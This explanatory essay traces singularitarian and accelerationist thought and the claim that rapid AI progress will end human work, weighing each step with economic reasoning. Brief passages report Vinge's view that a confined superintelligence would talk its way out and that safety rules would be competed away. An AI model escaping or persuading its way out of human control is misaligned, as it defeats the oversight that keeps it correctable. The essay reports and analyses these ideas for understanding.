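# Accelerationists, singularitarians and the claim that fast AI progress will end the need to work

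## What the two movements are, and the claim in four steps

Singularitarians and accelerationists are two overlapping groups of people who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) soon. Singularitarians expect machines smarter than people to transform the world and think the result can be good. Accelerationists hold that society should speed up technological progress, or the capitalism that drives it, and stop trying to restrain it. Some members of both groups also promise that people who work hard on AI now will bring forward a time when nobody has to work. Others, including leading figures in the recent effective accelerationism movement, expect that there will always be more work to do.

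### The singularity

The promise about work is older than either movement's name. The British statistician I. J. Good made it in a December 1958 lecture at an IBM research laboratory in New York State. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, capable enough to design a better machine. At that point, he thought, an "explosion" would occur. People would hand over every problem of science and technology to machines, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

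Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) set out the argument in the form that most later writers cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to explain to people how to stay in control of it.

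Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at no less than £100,000 million, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

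Good's 1965 argument covers invention, which is mental work, but not bricklaying or nursing. His 1959 lecture moves directly from machines that solve all technical problems to people who need not work, with no separate argument about physical work. A machine that solves every engineering problem could presumably design robots for that work, but this is an extra premise, and it raises the question of what the robots would cost.

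Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. His own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use of it in print to a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. He gave a fuller version in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, where he described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had already talked of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself defined the Singularity by the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He argued that once something smarter than people drives progress, it speeds up, and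 people can no longer foresee or follow where it goes.

He named four ways of getting there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Along the way, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and leave the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, until the old predictions of "true" technological unemployment came true.

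Vinge disagreed with Good about control, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later talk its way out. He also expected little from built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. If Vinge was right, Good's condition that the machine be docile is very hard to meet.

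A singularitarian is someone who thinks the singularity is possible and desirable and, in the stricter sense, also works to bring it about. According to *Singularitarianism* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the future of AI, Mark Plus coined the term and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then narrowed it to mean active, principled work towards a singularity that would benefit all of humanity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others have used it more loosely, and some writers apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity. Vinge fits that last usage, but he is a doubtful case under the others because he was never sure the singularity was desirable.

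### Accelerationism and its branches

The word "accelerationism" began as a criticism. Shaviro (2015), in *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism*, credits the theorist Benjamin Noys with coining it in 2010 for the political view, which Noys rejected, that things have to get worse before they can get better, so the only way out of capitalism is through it. Shaviro traces the idea to Marx and Engels, whose *Communist Manifesto* describes capitalism as inherently dynamic. *A Marxist heresy?* traces the word to Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative* and notes that others later took up the idea with approval.

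Much of what Noys named already existed. In the 1990s the English philosopher Nick Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* reports that he is widely called "the father of accelerationism", and that his central idea is that capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence that nobody can contain. His thinking became right accelerationism. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who wanted to turn technology towards a society after capitalism, gave the left form its manifesto in 2013. The two branches agree about speed but disagree about whether the market should survive it. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* records that the early camps on Twitter called themselves "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc", where "u" stands for "unconditional".

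Newcomers are likely to meet another use of "accelerationism" in the news. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) observes that violent actors on the very far right now use the word for attacks meant to speed up social conflict. Noys sees a family resemblance to Land's politics, though this use looks unrelated and has no bearing on whether AI will end work.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the youngest branch. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long supported work on the dangers of AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon. On 10 July 2022, Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from thermodynamics and presents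 life as matter that rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. The movement caught the attention of prominent people in technology, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

Noys finds that e/acc borrows from Land, which places it in the right-wing branch of accelerationism. It also has ties to singularitarianism. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter's piece from Turing Church, says the movement is really about everything "we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists", an older online circle interested in subjects such as nanotechnology, mind uploading and space settlement. This overlap is part of why the two movements are hard to tell apart. The same person can expect a singularity, as Vinge did, and want the market to speed it up.

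### Wages, capital income and the sizes of automation

People earn income from production in two main ways. They receive wages, salaries and benefits for working, and capital income, which includes profit, interest and rent, for owning something used in production, such as a building, a machine, software or shares in a company.

The labour share is the part of output that goes to people for working. For the official American series, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines it as labour compensation divided by the value of output in current dollars. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7 percent for American business outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

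Total wages can rise even when the labour share falls, because they equal the labour share multiplied by output. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while the share drops from 60 percent to 40 percent, total wages rise from 60 to 80, though owners' income rises far more, from 40 to 120. The end of work is the extreme case, in which the labour share approaches zero. Total wages can then fall towards zero however large output becomes, and a person who owns nothing depends on a gift, a public payment or some other claim on what the owners receive.

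GDN Online, reporting the previous quarter's figure in August 2026, noted that the share had been falling for decades. It pointed to the weakening of organised labour and the move of well-paid manufacturing abroad. It listed automation as a more recent influence and AI only as a potential one, so it would be a mistake to attribute the present low figure to AI.

"Automation" can mean automating a task, a job or all work. A bookkeeper, for example, might enter invoices, reconcile accounts, chase late payers and explain the figures to the owner of a small firm. Software that enters the invoices automates a task. The bookkeeper still has a job, and may take on more clients with the time saved. Machines automate the job when they do all of its tasks, or so many that the owner can handle the rest. Even then the bookkeeper can look for different work, perhaps in an occupation that does not exist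 yet. Work ends only if machines can also do whatever the bookkeeper would have moved to, and do it more cheaply. People have seen machines automate tasks and jobs for two centuries, but they can learn little from that about what would happen if there were no other work to move to.

Two terms describe the far end of this range. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every kind of work a person can do. Full automation means that machines can do all paid work, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as people. The two differ mainly in cost. A robot that can clean a hotel room, but costs ten times a cleaner's wage to use, would not replace the cleaner.

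Good's 1965 paper mentions B. V. Bowden, who had told British television viewers in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he replied that anyone who could build one could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the money. That is a guess, and it covers only thinking machines, not machines that lift and carry. But it addresses a condition for AGI to lead to full automation, which is that the machines must be economical compared with people.

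### The claim in four steps

The belief that hard work now will free everyone from work later combines four separate claims:

1. AI will be able to do all necessary work.
2. Working faster now brings that day closer, and closer is better.
3. The output will be enough for everyone.
4. People will receive it without working and will be freer for it.

The first step is a forecast about machines. It covers only "necessary" work, so it could come true without full automation. People might still pay to hear a human sing long after machines had taken over farming and medicine.

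The second step claims both that extra effort will speed up AI progress and that this would be good. Extra effort might make little difference if rivalry between companies and governments already sets the pace. Or it might speed up progress and bring about a disaster sooner.

The third step is about how much the economy produces. The first three steps don't guarantee the fourth, which is about who has a right to that output. An economy could produce enough for everybody and still pay nearly all of it to the owners of the machines. The fourth step also contains a judgement about freedom, and someone who lives on a payment from others, and could lose it, might not be free in the sense intended.

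Vinge accepted some of these steps but not others. He expected true technological unemployment, which is close to step 1. He also thought that the singularity, if it was possible at all, would come even if every government in the world feared it, because each advance in automation gave such an advantage to whoever had it. But he did not think that sooner was better. He wrote that, for all his optimism about technology, he sometimes felt he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He could imagine the singularity leading to a golden age or to human extinction.

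The camps differ over these steps. Singularitarians mostly accept step 1 but disagree with one another about the timing in step 2. Leading effective accelerationists welcome fast progress but deny that work will run out. Advocates of full automation want machines to take over all work as soon as possible. Left accelerationists think people will have to win step 4 through politics.

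## The singularitarians and the call to reach superintelligence quickly

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced two new web pages to the extropian mailing list. One of them, *Staring Into The Singularity*, tried to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than people would be. His announcement, *Sites* (1996), promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It also called discussion of life after the singularity futile, and gave no account of how people would spend their days then.

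### Yudkowsky's case for haste

*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the arithmetic that opened the page. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years and that AIs take over the research behind the doubling once they match people. Two years later, their speed doubles. They then need only one year to do the next two years' worth of research, then six months, then three. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, by which point speed has, on paper, passed every limit. Using then-current figures for computers and an estimate for the brain, Yudkowsky arrived at 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

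The sum holds only if nothing but research takes time. A chip factory takes years to build, however quickly its designers think. Even a fixed delay of a few months per doubling would reduce the explosion to ordinary exponential growth, though it would still be very fast.

Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built quickly because people suffer in the meantime. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He listed evils from child abuse to tyranny and wrote, "I'm working to stop it. All of it. Permanently." He reasoned that people had so far lacked the knowledge and power to defeat these evils, and that a much greater intelligence would have both. He concluded that anyone who wants to help should help build it, since success would deal with every problem on the list at once.

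For this to work, the new mind has to be willing as well as able. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a reply to a sceptic on the same mailing list, Yudkowsky explained why he was sure it would be. Most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If you keep asking what each goal is for, you end up with goals that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. A sufficiently smart mind would notice this and look for a goal that justified itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life. He expected such a goal, if it existed, to hold for every mind, much as a correct explanation of consciousness would. He hadn't found it, so his interim goal was to create a mind that could.

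He concluded that "the Powers", his word for minds far beyond the human level, would be ethical. If human lives had objective meaning, he argued, the Powers would know it, and if they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He even thought that building in fixed rules like the Laws of Robotics was dangerous, because they could backfire.

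This argument has a large gap, because a mind could question all its goals and find nothing to replace them, or find something that has no place for people. Yudkowsky was confident that neither would happen because he believed human lives have meaning, and he said this was "not all faith, but the rest is unpublished".

His second reason for haste was that he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, which he feared would lead to a war that destroyed humanity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He stated that these dates were deadlines, not forecasts. In the *Principles*, he argued that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence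 could at least have a conscience.

He saw nothing to gain from delay, which would leave the same choice to a later generation and condemn people already alive, including his four grandparents, to die of old age. He thought the coercion needed to enforce a delay would drive the research into secret programmes, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

On the argument from suffering, every day of delay does harm whatever the circumstances, whereas the argument from the race supports speed only while something worse is close to arriving. Nanotechnological war did not arrive by 2010, so that prediction, at least, was wrong, but the more general worry about which dangerous technology comes first does not depend on the date.

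### Who the singularity was for

The *Principles* also set out Yudkowsky's stricter definition of "singularitarian". Under the principle of Activism, a singularitarian had to act to make a singularity more likely. He offered rough scores of 25 percent for helping when a chance came up, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for planning and creating them. The mailing list for singularitarians that started in March 1999 was similarly practical. Its launch notice, *LIST: Singularitarians*, restricted it to "specific efforts and immediate choices" and ruled out futuristic debate.

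Another principle, Globalism, ruled out wanting a singularity only for oneself. Yudkowsky wrote that a person who wants a private singularity is no more a singularitarian than a person who wants liberty only for himself is a libertarian. Someone who hoped to be the first human to move into a computer, leaving everyone else behind, would not qualify. The principle did not require altruism. Singularitarians could be in it "for the godhood" if they believed that godhood was open to everyone, and they could expect the singularity to exterminate humanity if they accepted that it would kill them too.

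Globalism comes close to the fourth step of the claim about work, that people will receive what the machines produce. But it includes no taxes, public ownership or payments. Yudkowsky thought it needed none, because he expected forces so large that differences between people would not matter. If he was wrong, and the first superintelligence obeyed its owner, the principle would express a hope about distribution without providing a way to achieve it.

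### What the early texts say about work

Freedom from work hardly features in this case for haste. The *Principles* lists poverty, pain, illiteracy and old age among its evils, but not drudgery or having to earn a living. The reward Yudkowsky wanted was "endless growth for every human being", in mind and in strength of personality, rather than leisure. He contrasted this growth with a sterile round of physical pleasures.

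One reader did conclude that work could stop. Yudkowsky (1997) recalls in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* that a professor he knew read *Staring*, liked it, and said that perhaps he would retire. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had found it incredible that anyone could read about the singularity and then sit back and wait for it, since he thought the singularity gave present efforts a point.

When he did write about jobs, he usually treated them as a source of trouble. A month later he posted part of an unfinished work, *The Economy Of Plenty* (1997), and commented that the economy would "either collapse or transform", depending on whether people were smart and flexible enough to redesign it. He said that similar thoughts had shown through in *Staring*. *The Plan to Singularity* lists truck drivers who have lost their jobs, along with Greenpeace and televangelists, among the groups whose reactions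 singularitarians need to worry about.

*Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 1998) is bleaker. It responds to a paper that modelled a "Weak Singularity", in which machine intelligence speeds up economic growth without taking the world beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, but if it happened he expected a significant fraction of mankind to die violently. He thought it might free the average person from having to earn money, but he did not expect leisure to follow. He pointed to the Middle Ages, when people who did not need to work spent most of their time fighting to conquer territory. This is weak evidence, because medieval nobles were a small armed class and most people who live without working today are children or pensioners.

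Yudkowsky did accept that machines could do the work. In December 1999 another member of the mailing list objected to a forecast of a world without work, arguing that any AI able to replace a human would in effect be human and would not work for nothing. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Futurism not so hard after all?* (1999) that this was "a tad anthropomorphic". He argued that people resent exploitation because evolution gave them selfishness and social instincts against it, and that an AI need not have either.

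Much later, Yudkowsky treated ordinary automation as a separate subject from superintelligence. *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that automation alone was a poor explanation for why jobs had not come back after the 2008 recession, because for centuries people whose jobs disappeared had found others.

### From haste to warning

Yudkowsky gave up haste in stages, the first less than two years after *Staring*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he said he had got "large chunks" of the earlier work wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. Yet he saw no reason to slow down. He argued that every previous generation had died and that some generation would have to face the choice between singularity and extinction, so "Why push it off, even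 if we could?" He wrote that his dedication would hardly change whether the probabilities were 0 or 90 percent.

At this point the argument was no longer about relieving suffering, because the 150,000 deaths each day cannot justify speed if the likely outcome is that everyone dies. It now depended on a willingness to see humanity replaced by something better, which few people who hope for an easier life would share.

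Yudkowsky's next change of view was more basic and concerned whether an AI would be benevolent at all. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated an AI's benevolence as dependent on how its designers build it. In a December 2004 mailing-list post that is evidently his, he wrote that he had been "so mistaken" about the inevitable benevolence of superintelligences. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) belongs to a series of posts about this period called "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete.

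In 1996 he had expected a smart mind to question its goals until it reached the right ones. He then dropped the premise that enough intelligence brings good aims with it, and later explained the alternative with a thought experiment. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die. Similarly, a mind that can rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it starts with, right or wrong, because it would judge any change to them by those same goals and see it as a loss.

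The first superintelligence should come as soon as possible if it will be good whoever builds it. But if its goals depend on its builders, and they do not yet know how to choose and install good ones, there is a strong reason to take more time.

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to start in July 2000 and that was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through a similar change. At first it aimed to build the AI itself. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* quotes its early website as saying that sparking the singularity was like any other grand challenge, in that "someone has to do it". The institute also argued that a strong effort might bring the transition forward by a few years and save millions of lives. Later it focused mainly on giving AI benevolent motives, though it still doubted that governments could enforce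 a restrictive treaty.

Yudkowsky kept hoping for a long time to build a safe superintelligence. In 2011 he still thought self-improving AI was the best way for intelligent life descended from humans to survive and thrive. In the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he wanted AI researchers to work in seclusion so that they would not bring the end nearer by publishing their results.

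Eliezer Yudkowsky now argues that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He does not expect researchers to learn within a few years how to give such a system reliably good aims, and he puts more hope in making people smarter by biological means. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case at length.

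Truthdig's hostile review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, notes that Yudkowsky first predicted the singularity for 2021 and then for 2025, and accuses him and his co-author of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind talk of safety. The failed dates are a fair reason to be wary of his timing. The accusation of hiding is harder to accept, since he has argued publicly for smarter-than-human minds since he was a teenager. He still hopes for them, but he no longer believes that hurrying is the way to get a good one.

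### Kurzweil's forecast

Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with a calmer message. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that technological change is exponential because people use each generation of tools to make the next. He adds that measures such as chip speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially, and that their rate of growth does too. He concludes that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

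If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, ten decades contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, for a total of 20,460. Counting the growth continuously gives a little under 15,000. Either way, half of the total falls in the last decade, so the result depends heavily on the doubling continuing to the end, which past chip prices can't establish. Outside computing, progress also has no obvious unit, so it is unclear what a "year of progress" measures there.

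Kurzweil uses the law to predict that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity will follow by 2045. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave the second date, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats both. Vinge had expected a point beyond which nobody could foresee events, but Kurzweil describes in some detail what will follow the singularity. He expects tiny devices in the brain to connect it to computers elsewhere, merging people with their machines so that human intelligence grows along with artificial intelligence.

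Kurzweil is optimistic about jobs. In his 2005 book, he expects nanotechnology to make physical goods very cheap, leaving most of their value in the information needed to produce them. He also expects machines to take over routine work while people move towards creating knowledge. In a chapter on employment in his 2024 book, he concedes that the transition will be painful for many. He expects governments to respond by expanding the safety net, with a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone without a work requirement), or something equivalent, in rich countries by the early 2030s. The law of accelerating returns does not support this forecast, because parliaments would have to vote for the payment even if cheaper computing made it easier to afford.

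The merger complicates the claim that AI will replace people, since the workers of 2045 would be partly AI. It might keep people capable of useful work, but it is less clear that anyone would pay them for it, because an employer who can rent the machine part alone has no obvious reason to pay for the person as well.

Kurzweil mainly treats the speed of progress as something to predict. He defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life, a much less demanding standard than Yudkowsky's principle of Activism. If progress follows a law, one person working longer hours will barely change the date of the singularity, and Kurzweil's best-known practical advice is to stay healthy enough to live until then. By contrast, the Singularity Institute's website described the singularity as something "we can actually go out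 and do", not as something that inevitably happens. Readers of Kurzweil who work nights to bring about the end of work therefore got their sense of duty from another source, even though they use his dates.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity Is Far*. He granted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds a century later, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He also argued that people still needed to deal with war, poverty and disease despite this prospect. That need remains even if Kurzweil's dates are right, because people who are poor before 2045 need help before then.

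### David Wood and urgency about preparation

The British futurist David Wood still calls himself a singularitarian, including on his business card, but he means something closer to Yudkowsky's later view. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* sets out his belief that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades and would fundamentally change human existence. He also believes that people would find it very hard to control and that the outcome could be dreadful or wonderful.

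Wood rejects the premise behind the 1996 call for haste, that superintelligence gives rise to what he calls "superethics". He points out that clever people are often not good. An AGI's idea of the best ethics might not match ours, and might leave people in the position of ants on a building site. A perfect AGI might care for people, but the one engineers actually build might have defects. A company rushing to be first might also disable the mechanisms that would let its system refuse a harmful order.

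Wood does write that "there is no time to lose", but he is referring to safeguards. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* applies the phrase to his Singularity Principles, a set of recommendations for anticipating and managing AGI and other powerful technologies. Wood finds AGI before 2050 more credible than AGI by 2030, but he cannot rule out the earlier date, and he expects adoption of the principles to take a long time because some powerful interests will resist. He sees no shortage of effort to advance AI, since companies and armed forces already want better AI to beat their rivals, and each generation of AI helps to build the next.

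Wood makes more definite claims about work than Yudkowsky ever did. He expects machines powered by AGI to do every task that people are now paid to do, more cheaply and to a higher standard. *Disbelieve?* (2024), on his blog dw2, extends this to the jobs that new technology creates. If automation creates demand for robot repair engineers, robots will generally do that work better too. He calls this approaching change the "Economic Singularity" and offers six possible responses, including resisting it, accepting it and steering it. Waiting for the benefits would count as accepting it, while his own writing is mostly about steering it.

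Wood shares the hope for abundance. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), also on dw2, says that AI can provide more than enough clean energy, healthy food, secure housing and healthcare for everyone. But it gives equal weight to the danger from the small number of people who will control systems close to AGI. Yudkowsky once expected the singularity to affect everyone alike, but Wood thinks the first company to build AGI may become the richest and most powerful on the planet, and that everyone else's share of the abundance could depend on that company's owners.

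## Effective accelerationists: faster growth, and more work rather than less

Effective accelerationists share Wood's fear that a few people will control the most powerful AI, but they expect regulation to make that outcome more likely, and they want faster progress. They also do not promise an end to work. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, looks forward to a civilisation that commands far more energy and intelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen looks forward to cheap goods, rising wages and an endless supply of jobs.

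### From thermodynamics to markets

Jezos and bayeslord begin their founding notes of July 2022 with "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that matter that absorbs energy from its surroundings and gives off heat tends, under the right conditions, to settle into arrangements that are good at doing both. Jezos and bayeslord think life began this way.

They then make a much larger claim, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do something useful) and turns it into entropy. The word "exponentially" has a basis in physics. In the late 1990s Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks published related results about systems that an outside force drives away from equilibrium. Crooks showed that the odds of a process running forwards rather than in reverse grow exponentially with the entropy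 it produces, so a change that gives off a lot of heat is very hard to undo. But this result applies only to a process and its own reverse, and doesn't determine which of many possible futures will happen. For example, a seam of coal would produce plenty of entropy if it burned, yet it can lie underground for 300 million years.

Jezos and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of the same principle, because living things that copy themselves consume more energy. They treat intelligence as a faster version of evolution, because an organism that spots patterns can find resources more quickly. People then form companies and states, which the two founders call "meta-organisms". Under capitalism these compete, and resources flow to the ones most useful to civilisation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is itself "a form of intelligence".

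One can make a good case for that conclusion without thermodynamics. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and thousands of manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less copper. No planner has to work out who can best do without it. But markets respond to wants only when somebody can pay. If people lost their wages and had no other income, an economy could be highly intelligent in this sense and still leave their wants unmet.

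Jezos and bayeslord next argue for variance, by which they mean many people trying many different things. They rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half of an economy's capital is in firms growing at 2 percent a year and half in firms growing at 10 percent. Average growth is 6 percent, and it rises by about 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster firms come to make up more of the total. If the two rates were 5 and 7 percent, the average would be the same but would rise only a sixteenth as fast. The average rises because the slower firms' share of capital shrinks, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens to the people who work in those firms.

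Effective accelerationists argue that regulation does harm by reducing variance. Jezos and bayeslord say that officials see only part of what is happening, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that whoever corrupts the top controls everything below. They add that even a government that could watch everyone would fail, because it would have to use models simple enough for people to understand. This is a fair argument against planning an economy in detail, but a weaker one against particular rules, since a government can ban lead in petrol without modelling the whole economy.

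The process is supposed to end in the "technocapital singularity". Technocapital means technology and markets seen as a single process, in which profits pay for better machines and better machines bring more profits. Vinge defined the singularity as the arrival of a mind smarter than people. Jezos and bayeslord describe theirs as the limit that the process approaches, and they ask readers to have faith in the process and help it along.

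The two founders of effective accelerationism declare no particular loyalty to biological life, and people need not remain at the centre of the future they want. Jezos counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who expect consciousness to need non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. They don't worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning capable machines with no inner experience, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete it, but they give no evidence for this. If they are wrong, the most successful civilisation by their measure could have no conscious members.

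Jezos and bayeslord promise growth and new forms of mind. They do not discuss wages, leisure or unemployment, and the only work they praise is on technology that would carry intelligence beyond biology. They do not promise that working long hours now will free people from work later. Mother Jones quotes Verdon as calling charity a waste because a charity is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation", and advising people to invest in startups instead. By that standard, paying people who produce nothing would also be a waste.

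### What e/acc takes from Nick Land

Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon still holds this view. In a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he called himself "Landian" in the sense that he believes capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

E/acc mostly leaves out Land's view of what this means for people. His best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." A supporter's blog post, *Effective Accelerationism* (2024), calls this a favourite quotation, "both interesting and terrifying", and then moves straight to the hope that human consciousness will merge with AI at will. Land's sentence rules out that kind of survival. The tone also differs. According to Blaze Media, Land ties his subjects together through "occult delirium" and knotted "theory fictions",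 whereas Verdon writes about equations and founding companies.

Earlier accelerationists noticed the change. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), on the blog Xenogothic, describes e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism" and quotes a reply from Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator. Tan called himself a moderate Democrat. He said technological optimism was at the core of e/acc and its supporters cared about creating as much human abundance as possible. The blogger found this very funny because it seemed to confirm that e/acc was centrist.

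Tan wants abundance for humans, while Jezos and bayeslord, in the founding notes, want more intelligence and do not much mind whose it is. These aims are compatible as long as people are useful to growth. If machines came to do everything better, someone with Tan's aim would have to defend humans' share of the abundance, which pursuing growth alone would not require.

### Andreessen on work

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Land and Kurzweil among his "patron saints" and borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine". But he reverses Land's meaning by insisting that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He also calls for deliberate effort to ensure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true, whereas Kurzweil's own account gives hard work almost no role.

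He makes three arguments that technology creates work. First, he holds that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds, so technology should raise wages by raising productivity. Second, he agrees with the economist Milton Friedman that human wants are infinite, so demand never runs out and job growth "can continue forever". Third, he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. He believes this guarantees high employment at any level of technology, though the principle does not by itself guarantee a wage anyone could live on.

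The argument about wages works while machines automate only some of a worker's tasks, but it can fail once machines do the whole job, because employers can then use them instead of hiring people. Andreessen expects machines mainly to make people more capable, and he sees no limit to this.

He also thinks people ought to work. He writes that a universal basic income would reduce people to "zoo animals" farmed by the state, and that man was meant to be useful, productive and proud. He quotes Nietzsche's description of the Last Man, who is comfortable, lacks ambition and works only as a pastime, and calls this figure an enemy. On this view, ending the need to work would be bad even if everyone had plenty.

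Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and he argues that markets produce the wealth to pay for one. His comparison of people to zoo animals combines two objections to a universal payment. The first is that people decay without useful work. He gives no evidence for this, and many pensioners and heirs live on money they do not currently earn without seeming to decay. The second is that the state would control the people it supports. This objection is stronger, because someone whose whole income comes from the state has little power to bargain with it.

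His hopes for prices conflict with his hopes for jobs. He wants physical goods to become as cheap as pencils and as many prices as possible to fall to effectively zero. People could then meet today's needs with very little work, and he welcomes the wider choice of how to live that this abundance would bring. Some might choose to stop working early and live on savings. Because wants are infinite, there will always be something left to buy, but each person can still decide that it isn't worth another year of work.

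### Falling prices and the 2026 campaign

On a podcast from the payments company Stripe in October 2025, Andreessen called it a fallacy that AI would destroy all jobs and leave people poor, as Burleigh (2025) reports in *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*. He also argued that even if AI did replace workers on that scale, productivity would rise so much that prices would collapse, and something that now costs $100 might sell for a penny.

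That is a fall by a factor of 10,000, so someone with $5,000 in the bank could buy what $50 million buys today. But a person with no wage, savings or public payment could not afford even the penny. Someone with a $200,000 mortgage would still owe all of it, in dollars that had become far harder to earn. Land would probably not get much cheaper, since machines cannot make more of it where people want to live. Central banks try to prevent deflation, so they might create enough money to hold prices up. The gain would then appear as higher incomes for somebody, and people without wages would need a claim on those incomes.

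Andreessen also expects change to come slowly, because many American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service. He said ChatGPT was almost certainly already a better doctor than your doctor, but that it cannot legally be your doctor. His forecast of slow change is plausible, but it is awkward for him because it relies on the kind of rules he attacks in his manifesto, and these jobs would lose their protection if deregulation succeeded.

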